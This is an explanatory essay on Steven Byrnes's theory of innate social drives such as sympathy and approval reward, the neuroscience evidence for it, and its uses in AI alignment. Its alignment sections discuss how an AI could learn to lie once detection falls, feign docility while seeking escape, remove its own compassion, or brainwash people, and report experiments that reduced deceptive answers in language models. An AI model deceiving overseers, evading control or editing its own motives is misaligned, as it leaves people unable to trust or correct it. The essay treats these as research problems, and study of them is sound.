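| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about Anna |
|---|---|---|
| Anna sees a friend | Sympathy reward: she wants the person to be happy | Approval reward: she wants the person to think well of her |
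| Anna sees an enemy | Schadenfreude reward: she wants the person to suffer | Provocation reward: she wants to pick a fight |

Sympathy reward makes a friend's happiness pleasant and a friend's suffering unpleasant, so people help their friends. Byrnes thinks it also underlies much moral reasoning, because a principle such as "prevent suffering" appeals to people partly through the feelings it calls up.

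But Anna can also end her discomfort without helping Ben. She can stop thinking about him, or change any of the four quantities in the formula. She can come to see him as less than a person (c), as unimportant (a) or as an enemy (f), or persuade herself that he is fine (p). Byrnes thinks people do all of these things, often without noticing. He therefore traces some dehumanization and indifference to the same drive that produces compassion. He suggests that people keep looking at a suffering friend anyway because anxiety holds their attention and because they like to think of themselves as compassionate.

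Research on prejudice supports part of this. Giner-Sorolla, Martínez and colleagues conclude in *Emotions as constituents, predictors and outcomes of dehumanization* that hostile emotions can promote the dehumanization of other groups. But the formula treats hostility and dehumanization separately. If c is 0, r is 0 whatever the other values are, so a torturer who saw his victim as an object would be indifferent to the victim's pain. He would enjoy it only if he saw the victim as both a person and an enemy.

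Sympathy reward can also respond to the wrong things or lead to the wrong actions. People feel sorry for teddy bears, and Byrnes puts Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who tried to help the chatbot LaMDA, in the same category. Sympathy reward also gives people some motive to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink against her wishes. Byrnes thinks approval reward usually prevents this, because the friend would be furious.

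### Approval reward

Byrnes now derives the wish for approval from the circuit that produces sympathy, though he originally assumed it needed a separate one. The innate detectors respond strongly when someone turns to face Anna, makes eye contact or calls her name, and at those moments the other person is usually thinking about her. The circuit is therefore most active when other people's feelings are about Anna, so she learns to want people to feel good when they think of her.

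*Social drives 2* uses this to explain why people seek credit, avoid blame, pursue prestige and follow social norms. Approval matters more when it comes from someone whose presence is arousing, so a compliment from a famous person can be thrilling, while one from a small child may hardly register. Thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds for the same reason. The norms can be almost anything, so the same drive can make a person honest in one group and ruthless in another.

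It also leads people to flatter those they admire, hide problems that might reflect badly on them, and compete for credit. Powerful people can choose their company, so they tend to surround themselves with people who praise them.

Because thoughts can trigger the reward, Anna can also get a little of it by imagining how she would look to someone she admires. Byrnes guesses that many people do this thousands of times a day, and he equates the resulting feeling with pride. This is also why he expects people to follow norms when nobody is watching. Anna may feel uneasy about a theft even if she is sure nobody will find out, just as she might feel uneasy sitting on a sealed box with a spider inside. He is less sure that the unease would last if she repeatedly got away with stealing.

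One commenter on the essay objected that approval can't explain how people began to punish those who break norms. Anna might scold a liar to impress friends who value honesty, but only if her friends already take scolding as a sign of honesty. Byrnes replied that punishment could begin with ordinary conflicts. If Alice can't have pizza because Beth wants sushi, Alice starts to see Beth as an enemy and gets angry. People learn that anger shows what someone cares about, and they can then use it to advertise their values. This is plausible, but Byrnes admits he hasn't worked out how such a conflict changes the friend-or-enemy setting.

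An experiment with two-year-olds suggests that at least some sympathy doesn't depend on approval. In 2012 Robert Hepach, Amrisha Vaish and Michael Tomasello measured children's pupils, which widen with arousal, while an adult struggled to reach an object. The children's pupils shrank about as much whether they or someone else helped the adult, and stayed wider when nobody helped. If the children had mainly wanted credit, another person's help should have satisfied them less.

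### Evidence for innate detectors of other creatures

The first step in Byrnes's account has the best support. In 1975 Carolyn Goren and colleagues showed patterns to 40 newborns with a median age of nine minutes. The babies turned their eyes and heads further to follow a simple drawing of a face than to follow one with the same features scrambled.

The features that attract newborns seem to be crude. In 2005, Teresa Farroni, Mark Johnson and colleagues found that newborns preferred an upright face-like pattern with dark blobs on a pale background, but not one with pale blobs on a dark background. Adding dark spots inside the pale blobs, like pupils, restored the preference. In 2002, Farroni and colleagues reported that babies two to five days old looked longer at a face looking at them than at one looking away. This fits Byrnes's idea of an innate detector for eye contact.

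Some researchers think newborns merely prefer patterns with more detail in the upper half. In 2004 Viola Macchi Cassia, Chiara Turati and Francesca Simion found that newborns showed no preference for photographs of normal faces over scrambled ones that were equally top-heavy. A general visual bias may therefore explain the human results. Such a bias would still pick out faces in ordinary life, and Byrnes's proposal requires only a rough cue to train the predictors.

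Chicks provide a cleaner test because researchers can hatch them in the dark. In 2010, Orsola Rosa-Salva, Lucia Regolin and Giorgio Vallortigara reported that chicks with no experience of faces preferred to approach a face-like pattern over an equally top-heavy pattern that didn't resemble a face. In 2005, Vallortigara, Regolin and Fabio Marconato found that newly hatched chicks also preferred dots that traced the joints of a walking hen to dots that moved at random. The chicks didn't prefer a hen's movement to a cat's, so the detector responds to animal movement in general. Two-day-old human babies also look longer at the dots of a walking hen than at randomly moving dots.

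Chicks also show how a crude detector and a learner can work together. Soon after hatching, a chick learns to follow a particular object, normally its mother. In 1984 Gabriel Horn and Brian McCabe damaged a small region of the chick forebrain needed for this learning. Chicks that had learned to follow a box lost much of their preference for it, but the damage had little effect on chicks that had learned to follow a stuffed hen. The innate attraction to hens evidently depends on other circuits.

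The location of the detectors is less certain. Byrnes expects a face detector in the superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain. In 2024 Gongchen Yu, Richard Krauzlis and colleagues found cells there in macaques that responded more strongly to faces than to other objects within 40 milliseconds, before the face areas of the cortex would respond. But when the researchers inactivated the relay that carries visual signals from the eyes to the cortex, the cells' visual responses almost disappeared. The fast detector therefore seems to depend on the early visual cortex, at least in adult monkeys.

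In the same year, Dmitry Kobylkov, Vallortigara and colleagues reported finding face-selective cells in week-old chicks that had never seen a face. The cells were in a part of the forebrain often compared to the mammalian prefrontal cortex. Their response to faces may come from midbrain input. If it doesn't, a learning region contains innate content, which Byrnes's strict division rules out.

Studies of monkeys raised without seeing faces have given conflicting results. In 2008, Yoichi Sugita found that such monkeys preferred pictures of faces to pictures of other objects. The face-deprived monkeys that Arcaro and Livingstone studied showed no such preference and looked mostly at hands. An innate face detector may therefore need early experience to keep working, or it may be too weak to guide an older monkey's gaze.

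### Evidence for shared feelings

Studies of rodents bear on the later steps. In 2006 Dale Langford, Jeffrey Mogil and colleagues gave mice a mildly painful injection and tested them in pairs. The mice showed more signs of pain when the other mouse was also in pain, but only if the two had lived together. Familiarity could be acting as Byrnes's friend-or-enemy setting.

In a 2011 experiment by Piray Atsak, Christian Keysers and colleagues, rats that had received electric shocks froze when they saw another rat get a shock. Rats without that experience froze much less. This is what you would expect if a predictor must first learn from the animal's own pain. But a rat that squeals during a shock may also learn to associate squealing with pain. Another rat's squeal would then frighten it even if it didn't simulate the other rat's feelings.

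Byrnes guesses that the predictor for simulated feelings is in the medial prefrontal or cingulate cortex. In 2019 Maria Carrillo, Keysers and colleagues found cells in the cingulate cortex of rats that responded both when a rat felt pain and when it saw another rat receive a shock. Inactivating the area made rats freeze less when another rat was in distress, but not when they heard a tone that signalled a shock to themselves. The result fits Byrnes's guess about location but doesn't show that the cells learned by the rule he proposes.

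Rats also act on another rat's distress. Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues reported in 2014 that rats freed trapped strangers of a familiar strain but not of an unfamiliar one. Rats that had grown up with another strain freed members of that strain but not of their own, so the preference came from experience rather than genetic similarity. In 2016 Bartal and colleagues found that rats given a drug that reduces anxiety still opened a container to get chocolate but no longer freed a trapped companion, as Byrnes would expect if arousal multiplies sympathy. But he concedes that the 2014 result doesn't require his mechanism, since rats might simply have an innate liking for the sound of a contented rat.

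People who can't feel pain provide a partial test in humans. In 2006 Nicolas Danziger and colleagues studied 12 patients born unable to feel it. When the patients saw injuries without hearing or seeing the victim react, they rated the pain lower than other people did, but they judged pain from facial expressions about as well. Personal experience of pain therefore seems to help people respond to an injury itself, though they can learn what a grimace means without it. The study can't refute Byrnes's account, since these patients still feel other kinds of displeasure that could train a predictor.

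### The steps without a direct test

Nobody has identified the proposed flag for the presence of another person, or shown that it responds to the thought of a person as well as to a face. Nobody has observed the brain turning attention away from the body for a fraction of a second, or turning off learning in the relevant predictor at that moment. Byrnes says that, to his knowledge, the friend and enemy cells have not been discovered. He expects them to be two groups of neurons that inhibit each other, like the hypothalamic cells for hunger and fullness. The claim that one circuit produces both sympathy and approval is also untested.

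The attention step is especially hard to check by introspection. People overestimate how continuous their awareness is, so failing to notice a gap in awareness of one's body is not evidence against the step. Byrnes makes this point to defend the idea, but it also rules out the most obvious way to disprove it.

The friend-or-enemy setting is similarly flexible. A commenter on *Social drives 1* asked how the theory explains admiration for a rival or compassion for an injured enemy. Byrnes answered that the setting can flip within a second or two as attention moves from one aspect of a person to another. The commenter then proposed recording activity in the cheek muscles used for smiling and the brow muscles used for frowning while people thought about a rival's good and bad qualities. If the two attitudes can't occur at once, the two sets of muscles should be active alternately. Byrnes doubted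 that this or almost any other psychological experiment would settle much, because he could easily explain either result.

That is a serious weakness in the current theory, but research on animals could be more decisive. Byrnes suggests finding an innate face detector, tracing the cells it sends signals to and checking each one for the flag. Silencing the right cells should stop a rat from caring about a companion's distress without affecting the rat's own fear or its ability to recognise the companion.

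### Empathy as a by-product of learning

Beren Millidge, a researcher in AI and neuroscience, argued in 2023 that the brain needs no special machinery for basic empathy. His essay, *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, starts from the same kind of spillover as the three-cell example. A brain can't experience the reward for every possible situation, so it must learn a general model of which situations are good or bad. A good model of the world will represent "I am in pain" and "Ben is in pain" similarly, so the learned estimate of reward for one will extend to the other. Millidge thinks evolution later strengthened this tendency in some contexts and suppressed it in others, for example towards rivals.

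Byrnes replied in *Against empathy-by-default* by comparing tofu and feta, which look alike and are both picked up with a fork. Someone can still like tofu and hate feta without confusing them. A child might expect to like feta because it resembles tofu, but only until she tasted it. Similarly, a baby who enjoys hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else hugged, until it learned that other people's hugs don't feel like anything. Adults never confuse their own pain with a friend's, so they should have had plenty of chances to learn the difference.

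Byrnes accepts that thoughts about one's own feelings and other people's feelings overlap, and that evolution may have used this overlap. He argues, rightly, that overlap alone can't support a lasting motive if the learner keeps correcting itself. But this objection is weaker if something prevents the correction, as happens in his own theory. He says that when he raised the objection with Millidge, the reply seemed to involve such a mechanism, though he found it vague. The remaining disagreement is about how much innate machinery is necessary.

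Researchers could test this by training an artificial agent with a purely selfish reward in a world where other agents' injuries never affect it, and letting it keep learning long after it could tell their injuries from its own. If it kept avoiding other agents' injuries, that would support Millidge's account. If the avoidance faded, as Byrnes predicts, natural empathy would need further explanation. In animals, Millidge's account would gain support if concern for others survived the loss of every hypothalamic and brainstem circuit that detects other individuals, and if the strength of that concern depended mainly on how similarly the brain represented self and other.

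### Moral feeling as something people learn

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes gives culture a larger role. She argued in 2018 that even emotional contagion may be learned. For example, a baby smiles, its parent smiles back, and the baby comes to associate the sight of a smile with its own pleasure. If she is right, people who grew up seeing different expressions paired with their own feelings should respond to those expressions differently. Byrnes would also expect experience to shape these responses, but he proposes an innate circuit that turns them into a lasting concern.

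In a discussion of *Against empathy-by-default*, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett similarly argued that human morality is not really "in our DNA". In his view, people in societies with working laws and institutions learn that hurting others rarely benefits them, and they come to treat this lesson as a moral principle. He thinks this makes their promises more credible, because others are more likely to trust someone who believes theft is wrong than someone who only finds it unprofitable. He expects that if a society made slaughtering animals illegal and taboo, most people would eventually think it wrong to hurt them.

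Byrnes agrees that the content of norms varies enormously, but he denies that usefulness turns a habit into a moral rule. Wearing comfortable shoes and using a bookmark are usually good ideas, but nobody feels guilty about not doing them, and people drop such habits as soon as they stop being useful. He thinks norms feel different because people have an innate wish for approval. Barnett answered that people moralise the behaviour that others teach them to see in moral terms, but this doesn't explain why that teaching works.

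Philosophers who study norms also have to explain why approval is rewarding. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that since early in human history, approval and disapproval have passed norms from person to person by acting as reward and punishment. Approval could be rewarding because of an innate drive, or because children learn to value it when it comes before food and comfort. *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes a set of mental mechanisms for learning local rules, obeying them and punishing those who break them. If such a specialised system exists, approval reward and general learning would not be enough to explain how people follow norms.

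Comparing societies can help distinguish these accounts. In 2013 Bailey House, Joan Silk and colleagues tested children in six societies, including foragers, farmers and US city-dwellers. When sharing was costly, young children in all six behaved fairly similarly, and in middle childhood they began to resemble the adults around them. This pattern fits a shared starting point that culture later shapes. If very young children's concern for others varied between societies as much as older children's, that would favour Barnett and Heyes. Byrnes's account would gain support from evidence that children sought approval even where it had never brought them any other benefit.

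## What knowledge of human drives could do for AI alignment

Suppose neuroscientists confirm a circuit like the one in Byrnes's sketch and can predict how unpleasant Anna finds the thought of Ben's burn. To use that knowledge to make an AI safer, developers would have to write the drive as a reward function, decide what to change in it, train an AI with it, and test whether that AI cares about people. Any of these steps could fail.

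### Human-like instincts or specified goals

Developers of a social-instinct AGI would give it drives copied from humans and let it form its own goals through experience. They would trust it because they know how its goals came about, much as someone can trust a decent stranger without knowing his plans.

Developers of a controlled AGI start by choosing its goal, such as doing whatever they ask or designing a better solar cell without causing a catastrophe. One method would be to show the AGI labelled examples of a concept such as helpfulness and reward it whenever it has that concept in mind, until it wants to be helpful. But learned concepts become unclear in unfamiliar cases, such as whether it is helpful to talk a religious fundamentalist out of a false belief. An AGI that keeps learning will meet many such cases, and Byrnes knows of no good way to make it settle them the way its designers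 would want.

He wants researchers to pursue both approaches because nobody knows whether either will work, though he is somewhat more hopeful about social instincts. Kind people show that such instincts can lead to good behaviour at least some of the time, while there is no natural example of a controlled AGI. Developers might also combine the two, using control methods to debug a social-instinct AGI or adding compassion to a task-driven one as a safeguard against instructions with unexpected consequences. In 2025 he came to see the two approaches as points on a spectrum.

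### Describing the drive

The laboratory methods for studying hunger and loneliness in mice show what a circuit does, but a programmer needs the numbers. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a long review of ways that brain research might make AI safer, suggest calculating them from dopamine signals. The prediction-error formula can be rearranged to give the reward:

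r = δ + V(s) − γV(s′)

When the rat reached the cheese for the second time, δ was 5, the arm's value was 5 and no further reward followed, so r = 5 + 5 − 0 = 10. An experimenter who measured δ correctly but thought the arm's value was 3 would calculate r as 8. She therefore needs to know both which dopamine neurons carry δ and what the rat expected at that moment.

Researchers can also use inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from an animal's behaviour to find a reward function that would make its choices sensible. But many reward functions fit the same choices. An employee who never steals may value honesty or may only fear dismissal, and the difference matters a great deal to anyone who wants to copy him. Existing versions also work only for small problems and assume that animals choose more rationally than they really do.

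Mineault and colleagues consider song learning in birds the best-understood case of a reward that an animal computes internally. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and practises it. Its dopamine neurons fire more when a note comes out better than expected and less when it comes out worse. Marblestone writes in Asterisk that the bird's brain suppresses these error signals when it sings to a mate. The reward depends on the remembered song, so even a perfect description of the bird's innate circuits would not be enough to predict which notes it finds rewarding. A description of human approval would be incomplete in the same way, because people learn which norms their friends admire.

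### Writing a reward function

A small mistake in a reward function can reverse what an AI learns. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes gives the example of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games with a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing. If a programmer swapped the two numbers, AlphaZero would become very good at losing.

Punishing lies is harder, because the programmer can punish only the lies that somebody detects. Suppose an AI gains 3 units of reward from every lie and loses 10 if the lie is detected. If q is the chance of detection, the average reward from a lie is 3 − 10q, which is positive when q is below 0.3. An AI that is bad at deception therefore learns to be honest, but as it improves, q falls and lying starts to increase its reward.

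Byrnes argues in *Reward Function Design*, a companion glossary, that almost every reward function in the AI literature is "behaviorist", meaning that it depends on what an AI visibly does and ignores what it is thinking. He expects a capable AI trained with such a function to pretend to be docile while it looks for a chance to escape.

The social drives in his sketch take thoughts as inputs, which is why Anna can feel uneasy about a theft that nobody will discover. To copy these drives, developers would need the formula for r, the learned predictors that supply its inputs, and the switch that stops those predictors from learning at certain moments. The reward function would then depend on an internal network that keeps changing, so an error in the predictors would become an error in the AGI's motives.

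Some goals also require a reward function that keeps a record of the past. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that the usual kind, which depends only on the present situation and action, can't express certain tasks. Suppose an AI has to treat two people alike, either by helping both or by helping neither. Helping both can be a best choice only if helping each person earns at least as much as refusing, and helping neither can be a best choice only if refusing earns at least as much as helping. Helping and refusing must therefore earn the same, so the AI loses nothing by helping one person and refusing the other. A reward function that records how the AI treated the first person avoids this problem. Innate circuits may do something similar, since the aggression circuit in mice keeps a running total of provocations.

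### A field of reward function design

Engineers currently have little theory to guide them when they design an AI's rewards. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* explains that a task's true measure of success often gives an AI too little feedback to learn from, so experts substitute rewards that come more often and adjust them by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* applied eight simple checks to published reward functions for self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all of them. A reward for kindness would probably be harder to design, because kindness lacks the fairly clear measure of success that driving has.

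Byrnes wants reward function design to become a research field. He says a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning typically has a few paragraphs on what the reward function should be, and the rest is on how to maximise it. The few existing ideas include curiosity rewards and inverse reinforcement learning, though he doubts the second would solve the problems he worries about most.

Neuroscience would give this field working examples, and AI researchers would give neuroscientists a more precise language for describing them. Their aims would still differ, because neuroscientists want to know which function the brain computes, while AI designers want one that would make an AGI care about people, whether or not any animal has it. When a commenter suggested searching for good reward functions in simulations, Byrnes replied that a search is useful only if at least one candidate is safe. He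 thinks theorists haven't yet found a set of candidates that meets this condition, and he accepts that there may be none.

### Editing out spite and favouritism

Human social instincts include spite and favouritism, so it would be unwise to copy them unchanged. The simplified formula for Anna's reward, r = c × a × f × p, shows what an edit might do. If Ben were her enemy, f would be −1 and his burn would give her a reward of +4. If developers replaced every negative value of f with zero, the AGI would take no pleasure in an enemy's pain, but it wouldn't mind the pain either, because r would be zero. To make it care about everyone, they would have to keep f above zero for everyone, and to prevent favouritism, they would have to use the same value for everyone. The AGI would then find a bully's enjoyment rewarding, although the victim's distress would reduce its total reward.

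Byrnes thinks developers can and should leave out both hostile rewards, schadenfreude and provocation. He expects compassion and jealousy to depend on largely separate circuits, which would let developers strengthen one and weaken the other. But jealousy might share its innate reactions with the sense of fairness, in which case an AGI without jealousy might see nothing wrong with inequality. Nobody can settle this until someone works out the circuits.

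Developers can't keep sympathy and delete every other drive. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes argues that sympathy reward alone would lead a superintelligence to maximise pleasure, for instance by strapping everyone to tables and giving them heroin. He expects approval reward to oppose this, because it leads people to respect others' preferences and take pride in being honest. But the wish for approval also produces flattery and status-seeking, so the edited AGI would have to keep a drive with known faults.

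### Training under the new drives

The same drives can produce different goals in learners with different experiences. Byrnes rejects the popular idea of simply raising an AGI in a loving family, because a good upbringing works only if the learner has suitable drives. Some wolves and chimpanzees raised with great affection have later maimed people. But he warns against relying on the drives alone, since whole societies of people with ordinary social instincts have approved of slavery.

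Jilk, Herd and their co-authors proposed raising an AGI among people after giving it social drives. Byrnes thinks this would probably work but might be too slow. If the AGI ran a thousand times as fast as a brain, it could gain 20 years of experience in about a week. If it also needed 5,000 hours of live contact with people, that would take about seven months, and a competitor who skipped it would finish far sooner. Byrnes suggests the AGI could learn mostly from sped-up videos, perhaps with labels marking which characters it should admire. One reader objected that babies seem to learn much better from interacting than from watching.

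An AGI could also develop goals that oppose its own reward function. A planner judges a plan by its estimated value, V, which can differ from the reward the plan would bring. Many people avoid an addictive drug they would find rewarding, because they don't want to become addicts. Some addicts wisely take medication that blocks the drug's effect, which in a sense edits their own reward function. An AGI might similarly remove its own compassion if it decided that compassion interfered with its other projects.

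### Testing an AI that resembles people only in part

Byrnes thinks no AGI will be like a human being in every respect, so its developers won't be able to predict its behaviour just by looking at people. It will probably have no human body or childhood, its copied drives will be incomplete, and it might have ten times as many artificial neurons as a brain has real ones. Developers would need a theory of how drives and experience combine to produce moral judgement, and he says nobody has written a textbook on that.

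Even a faithful copy of a drive could fail in these conditions, because the drive depends on cues. The human brain's detectors for other people respond to faces, voices and touch. An AGI that grew up mainly among other AIs might learn to treat them as its own kind. Bartal's rats freed members of the strain they had grown up with and ignored members of their own strain. The AGI could similarly be compassionate towards AIs and indifferent to people, and a test in a simulated world of AIs wouldn't reveal that indifference.

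Greater intelligence might change an AI's motives too. Byrnes sees no obvious link between intelligence and goodness in people. He contrasts the mathematician Emmy Noether, who was brilliant and kind, with William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor who became notorious for his racist views. Even if there were a link, he wouldn't trust it to hold for minds far more intelligent than any person's.

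Developers will still need tests, because they are unlikely to be able to work out from theory how strong each drive should be. People with an extremely strong or weak drive often have serious psychological problems, and Byrnes wouldn't know how to find the right strength without data. A reader of his series proposed running many simulated agents with different settings and measuring how far their behaviour strays. This could expose bad settings, but only in the situations simulated. Nobody can safely set up the most important situation, in which the AI could overpower everyone.

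### Byrnes's turn from neuroscience to alignment

Byrnes turned to alignment in 2025 and found it much harder than neuroscience, partly because he lacked evidence. In neuroscience he could check an idea against decades of experiments, but nobody has built a brain-like AGI to experiment on. By the end of the year he thought the social-instinct and controlled approaches both had severe, perhaps unsolvable, problems, and he had no better plan.

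His biggest worry about human social instincts was that they may produce decent behaviour only in someone who thinks at human speed and lives among people of similar power. He argues with himself about this in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. When he is tempted to lie, he imagines being caught and feeling ashamed. A superintelligence could make plans so good that it couldn't imagine being caught. If it wanted admiration, it could also brainwash people into adoring it.

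Byrnes replies to his own objection by arguing that pride doesn't need a real audience. People care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and they don't try to brainwash the character. But pride may weaken if a person never meets real disapproval, and people with unchecked power often behave badly. Byrnes offers Lee Kuan Yew as a counterexample, saying that Lee stayed fairly sane and humble while leading Singapore for three decades. The example is doubtful because Lee's government detained political opponents without trial, and his power was tiny compared with what a superintelligence might have.

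Byrnes also fears that an AGI's goals about outcomes will override its scruples in the long run. An AGI needs some such goals to be useful. Someone who badly wants a result has a reason to weaken any scruple that stands in the way, but a scruple about lying gives them no equally strong reason to weaken their desire for the result.

He now tentatively favours an AGI that takes pride in finding the truth and saying it even when nobody wants to hear it, as some scientists do. The AGI would then work out what to do next. He describes his aim as finding plans that are merely "doomed" instead of "super-doomed".

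### Experiments with simpler systems

Researchers have already given some AI systems a crude form of concern for others. In 2024 and 2025, Marc Carauleanu and colleagues at the company AE Studio reported on a method called self-other overlap. They trained language models to process pairs of prompts in a similar way when the prompts differed mainly in whether they were about the model or someone else. In their test for deception, a burglar asks the model which of two rooms contains the more expensive object, and the researchers counted the answer as deceptive if it pointed him to the wrong room.

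| Model | Deceptive answers before | Deceptive answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 17.2% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 100% | 9.3% |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100% | 2.7% |

The effects are large, but it isn't clear that the models became more considerate. They may have learned to answer a question about Bob as if it were about themselves, and the test counted telling a burglar where the valuables are as a success, which is weak evidence of good character. Studies in which people's brains respond similarly to their own pain and to someone else's inspired the method, but it uses nothing that neuroscientists know about the hypothalamus. Byrnes's objection to Millidge's account of empathy may also apply, because further training could teach a model to separate itself from others again.

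Yi Zeng's group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences follows the brain more closely. In a 2022 model by Hui Feng, Zeng and Enmeng Lu, an agent first learns to connect its own simulated pain with its outward signs. The same signs in another agent then activate its pain neurons, which prompts it to rescue the other. In 2024 Feifei Zhao, Zeng and colleagues added a simulated dopamine signal and gave the agent its own task to balance against helping. The agent put helping first, and it became less altruistic when inhibitory neurons reduced its empathy. The order of events is similar to Byrnes's, since the agent's own pain trains its response to others. But the group bases the model on mirror neurons, whose role in human empathy is disputed, and its agents live in worlds so simple that the symbol grounding problem hardly arises.

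Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man tested agents that have to maintain their own bodily state. In one condition, an agent could observe its partner's state. In another, the partner's state affected its own. The agents helped each other only in the second condition. A simplified calculation with Keramati and Gutkin's formula, taking drive as the square of the energy shortfall, shows why. Suppose an agent is 2 units short of energy, its partner is 6 units short, and one piece of food supplies 2 units. Eating the food reduces the agent's own drive from 4 to 0, for a reward of 4. Giving it away reduces the partner's drive from 36 to 16. If a fraction w of the partner's drive counts as the agent's own, giving earns 20w, so the agent shares when w is above 0.2 but not when w is zero, even if it can observe the partner's state.

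That experiment draws on a theory of animal motivation, and its result supports Byrnes's view that recognising distress doesn't by itself make anyone care about it. But the researchers built in the connection between the two bodies, so the experiment can't show how a brain creates one.

Describing a set point to an AI is different from giving it a drive. In 2025 Roland Pihlakas and colleagues asked language models to keep quantities near a target over many rounds. The models often began well but later drifted into increasing one quantity without limit. The researchers borrowed the task from biology but tested ordinary language models.

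### The appraisal in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*

Mineault and colleagues think inferring what the brain is trying to optimise is promising but difficult. Marblestone, Payne and Zador co-wrote the review, so it isn't an outsider's verdict on Byrnes's ideas. It summarises his proposal for neuroscientists and recommends it as a synthesis, but doesn't evaluate it separately, since the proposal overlaps with others in the review.

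One obstacle is that different training goals can explain the same brain data equally well. The authors cite a comparison of two language networks, one trained to predict the next word and the other to translate German into English. Both predicted equally well how English speakers' brains responded to podcasts. Scores for how closely artificial vision networks match the brain have also hardly improved in six years. These examples concern the cortex, so they cast more doubt on inferring its cost functions than on tracing a hypothalamic circuit. For drives, the authors complain mainly of a shortage of data. They say scientists understand the rewards behind affection and parental care much less well than those behind food.

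Proponents of this research hope that drives with set points would make an AI less extreme. In a well-known thought experiment, a superintelligence told to make paperclips turns the whole world into them. An AI that wanted only a certain number would get less and less reward for each additional one. This would help, but an AI that wanted exactly a thousand paperclips might still seize a great deal of power to stop anyone from ever taking one away.

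The authors would copy human values selectively, leaving out aggression, power-seeking and sycophancy. They also suggest that AIs may need different values from people because the two should have complementary roles. In *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, an essay in The Transmitter, one of them concedes that many of the most relevant abilities are still poorly understood, including how people balance competing rewards.

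### Human cruelty, competition and language models

People with normal social instincts have kept slaves and carried out genocides, so an AGI that successfully copied those instincts might be dangerous too. Byrnes answers that if people can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like AGIs presumably can as well, and if people can't, humanity is lost anyway. But people restrain one another, and a million copies of one AGI, all with the same faults, might be much less likely to do so than a million different people.

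Competition could lead developers to remove the restraints they had installed. A company whose AGI refuses to mislead customers may lose business to one whose AGI will, and may respond by gradually weakening the drive behind that refusal. Byrnes has no complete answer. He assumes that other groups will build brain-like AGI within a year or two of the first, and perhaps within months, so well-meaning AGIs would have to help defend the world against ruthless ones. They would need great power to do that, and he trusts the wish for approval least in AGIs that have great power. People might also come to see docile AGIs as victims and demand AGIs with pride and ambitions of their own, which would restore the drives that developers had removed.

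The method may also be of little use for language models, which learn much about morality from text. One of Byrnes's commenters would rather have the world ruled by something with the morals of Anthropic's Claude Opus than by a random person. He thinks deliberate moral reasoning in writing is often better than instinct. If he is right, developers might do better to strengthen what the models have already learned.

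Byrnes replies that the problem of rewarding undetected lies will return if future language models get most of their abilities from reinforcement learning. Developers might then want rewards that depend on a model's thoughts. They still couldn't transfer the human circuit directly, because in his sketch Anna's concern for Ben begins with a predictor trained by her own pain, and a language model has no innate pain signal to train one.

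## Whether one line of research can advance without the other

In Byrnes's sketch, a circuit for sympathy can't work until a learner has trained the predictors that feed it. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that how a learner changes when reward arrives and how the brain calculates that reward are more or less independent questions. He argued that anyone who studies learning can use whatever reward is available, such as cheese or electric shocks. The case for studying drives first also depends on researchers being able to work out how the brain calculates reward while they still know little about the learner.

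### Studying learning with any reward

Learning from punishment doesn't require a brain. In the comments on *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes quotes a description of work that began with headless cockroaches and locusts. In a typical experiment, one leg gets a shock whenever it hangs low enough to touch salt water. Another animal's leg gets the same shocks at the same moments, whatever its position. Afterwards, the first leg stays out of the water more often than the second. The experimenters could use shocks to study learning without knowing why an insect would find them bad.

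Theories of the cortex can also do without an account of drives. O'Reilly (2026), in *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, argues that the cortex learns by predicting what it will sense next and comparing the prediction with the outcome, in cycles of about 200 milliseconds. This error concerns sensations, such as a ball that lands to the left of where you expected it, so it differs from the reward error δ. Many weak connections carry the prediction from the cortex to the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus. A few very strong ones then impose the outcome, and the pulvinar sends both back to the cortex in turn. If a is the activity of the cells at a connection, a simplified version of the learning rule is:

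change in connection strength ∝ a(outcome) − a(prediction)

In 2026, Jang and colleagues tested a prediction of this theory on connected neurons in a laboratory preparation. They made the neurons on both sides of a connection fire at 25 or 50 pulses a second for 100 milliseconds, then at either rate for another 100 milliseconds. After ten repetitions, the connection had strengthened if the rate rose, weakened if it fell, and stayed the same if the rate was constant. An older theory, that neurons strengthen their connection when they are active together, predicts the most strengthening at a constant 50 pulses a second.

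O'Reilly concludes that his own theory is the only one that sufficiently accounts for cortical learning, a conclusion he calls deliberately provocative. An experiment on a few firing patterns in a dish can't show that an intact cortex learns this way. But the theory supports Byrnes's point even if it is wrong. O'Reilly could develop it and simulate it in networks of spiking neurons without explaining how a brain decides that food is good or that a friend's pain is bad. Research on cortical learning can therefore advance without research on innate drives, which is part of what worries Byrnes.

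### Using the animal's own learner

The teams that studied hunger and loneliness in mice did not need a theory of the cortex. A mouse can already learn, so researchers can infer what it finds rewarding from its lever presses and choice of chamber without knowing how it learned to press or choose.

Researchers can also change a drive without changing the learner. Male prairie voles form lasting bonds with a mate, while male meadow voles generally don't. In 2004 Miranda Lim, Larry Young and colleagues used a virus to give male meadow voles extra receptors for the hormone vasopressin in the ventral pallidum, part of the structure that Byrnes removed from his learning subsystem. The treated males spent more time huddling with their partner than with a stranger. The experimenters didn't have to explain how a vole learns to recognise its partner. In Asterisk, Marblestone suggests broadening this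 approach by comparing the steering circuits of related species with different social instincts.

Behaviour is a less reliable guide to what an animal finds rewarding once the animal has formed habits. In 1982 the psychologist Christopher Adams trained rats to press a lever for sugar, then made the sugar disgusting by pairing it with illness. When the rats got back to the lever, those that had earned sugar 100 times pressed less, but those that had earned it 500 times pressed about as much as before. Someone who watched only the second group might conclude that sugar was still rewarding.

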